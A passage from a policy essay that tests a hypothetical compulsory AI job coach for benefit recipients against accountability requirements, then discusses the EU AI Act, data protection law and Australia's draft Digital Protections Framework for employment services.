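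DEWR accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations that concerned it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). For the later and larger group of faulty cancellations, DEWR uses its own data to identify the people most likely to be owed money, but then invites them to apply. Before launch, an agency can test its readiness by inventing a fault and checking whether staff can list, within a week, everyone affected and the amounts due.

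### An AI job coach

Suppose an employment agency introduces an AI job coach that all benefit recipients must use. Each week it sets tasks and chooses the wording of reminders, and it learns from which tasks people complete. When someone misses two tasks in a month, the coach recommends suspending their payment, and an officer usually approves the suspension within minutes. The coach explains why it chose each task and lets people swap one task a week.

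| Requirement | Evidence | The coach as built | What a redesign would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcome | Repeated cases, some trials | Fails: learns only from completed tasks | Earnings after six and 12 months |
| Published losses | Argument | Fails: the developer picked the threshold | Share of cases near the threshold that deserve suspension |
| Hearing before loss of income | Repeated cases | Fails: officers suspend first | Suspensions without a prior hearing |
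| Audits and comparison group | Repeated cases for audits, argument for the group | Partly passes: a second officer rechecks 5% of recommendations, but there is no comparison group | Errors among flagged and unflagged people, and the difference from ordinary advice |
| Counting people who leave | Controlled studies | Fails: reports cover current claimants | Work and benefit status of everyone who started |
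| Rewards first | Trials of rewards, argument for the order | Fails: offers none | Attendance with and without a fixed reward |
| Consent and exit | Argument | Fails: compulsory | Time needed to switch to an adviser |
| Retesting | Cases, mostly Australian | Passes: reruns lawyers' test cases before every update | Failed test cases in each version |
| Stopping and repair | Repeated cases | Partly passes: logs every decision, but has no stopping rule | Monthly errors, and days needed to repay everyone |

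The explanations and task swaps are good features that might prevent some unsuitable tasks, but they don't help a person whose payment stops before anyone asks why they missed the task.

A redesign would start with volunteers and take away the coach's power to recommend suspensions. Suppose 8,000 people join and the agency randomly gives half of them the coach. The results after six months might look like this:

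| | Coach (4,000 people) | Ordinary adviser (4,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by people still claiming | 80% | 60% |
| Still claiming | 2,200 | 2,480 |
| In work and no longer claiming | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Left the benefit without a job | 600 | 320 |

The full count shows no gain in employment and 280 more people with neither a job nor the benefit. The original reports would have shown this as a success, with more completed tasks and 280 fewer claimants. The agency should stop using the coach until it understands why these people left the benefit.

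### What the EU AI Act would do about it

The EU AI Act bans some AI practices and sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. AI that helps decide who is entitled to a benefit is high-risk, but an amendment postponed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

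One ban covers social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* summarizes an example from the official guidelines that is quite close to the job coach. In it, a public labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who is eligible for support, using unrelated data such as marital status, chronic illness or addiction history. A coach that used someone's addiction history to recommend a suspension would therefore seriously risk breaking the law.

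However, the coach needs health data to avoid setting tasks that people are too ill to do. The ban concerns unfavourable treatment, so an agency could probably use this data to excuse people from tasks, provided it kept the same data out of any recommendation to suspend.

The Act also bans manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. The law firm Wiggin explains that the guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion partly by how transparent the system is and whether the user consents. An agency could argue that a stern reminder is lawful persuasion even if it frightens some people off the benefit. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes that the Act's ban on predicting individual crimes does not cover administrative offences, which probably include many breaches of benefit rules.

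The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans because breaking them carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a national employment agency might pay nothing.

The Act's high-risk duties would improve the coach's data and oversight, and some agencies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. But no duty requires the agency to show that the coach gets people into work, to try rewards first or to repay everyone affected by a fault. Recital 12 also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so the Act would not have covered Robodebt or most of the Targeted Compliance Framework.

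### Data protection and Australia's draft framework

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act permits can still break data protection law. That law's limits on automated decisions would probably cover the coach's suspensions, because officers who approve them within minutes draw strongly on its recommendations. The limits offer less protection against the weekly tasks and messages, because a single reminder rarely has a serious effect, even if a year of them does. They also don't require the agency to measure whether the coach works.

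Australia's Digital Protections Framework is designed for employment services. Parliament required it in 2022 and said it must cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR drafted the framework but delayed it after the Robodebt inquiry to keep it consistent with planned government-wide rules. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later.

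A new draft went out for comment on 31 August 2026, and DEWR hopes to bring it into force in 2027. DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines* describes a set of principles and a public monitoring register that DEWR would update once a year. Principles can suit many programmes, but it is hard to tell when a system has failed to meet one. DEWR's description mentions no error limit, comparison group, stopping rule or automatic repayment. Yearly updates would also be too infrequent for an AI coach whose model changes every few weeks. Because the framework covers only employment services, it would not apply to a debt scheme like Robodebt. DEWR resumed some penalties in October, before the protections were in force and while it was still considering comments on the draft.

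### Cost, fraud and the human standard

A small agency could not afford to meet all nine requirements for every piece of software, and it should not have to. A voluntary app that only sends reminders needs an independent measure of its outcome, a count of the people who quit and an easy way to leave. Only systems that can take away someone's income need hearings and repayment drills. If these cost more than the job coach is worth, the agency can keep the coaching and stop the system from suspending payments.

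Continuing to pay people until a hearing will sometimes let a dishonest claimant collect money for longer, although missing an appointment is not fraud. In a system like Australia's, this would probably cost little. Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures in the Penalty Zone over about 27 months. An extra week's payment for each one, at the highest ordinary rate, would have cost about A$7.6 million, even if nobody had a good excuse.

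The objection is stronger for organized fraud with stolen identities, where the money can disappear within hours. An agency with specific evidence that a claimant is not who they say they are can reasonably hold the payment before a hearing, if it offers the hearing within a day or two. A high risk score alone should not be enough to justify this exception.

Human administrators would fail many of these tests too. Between July 2022 and July 2024, Australians made 11,652 complaints about employment services, 94% of them about human-run providers. Since providers served about 71% of job seekers in 2025, they probably drew around six times as many complaints per person as the online service. Some of that gap must arise because the people sent to providers have greater difficulties, but these figures give no reason to assume that human staff treat people better.

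The fair standard for the coach's error rate is therefore the error rate of human staff serving the comparison group. If the coach wrongly reports half as many people as providers do, rejecting it for missing a stricter target would leave claimants worse off. Claimants should get hearings and automatic repair whether the coach or a person made the mistake, because a claimant whose payments are wrongly suspended still has to pay rent in either case.
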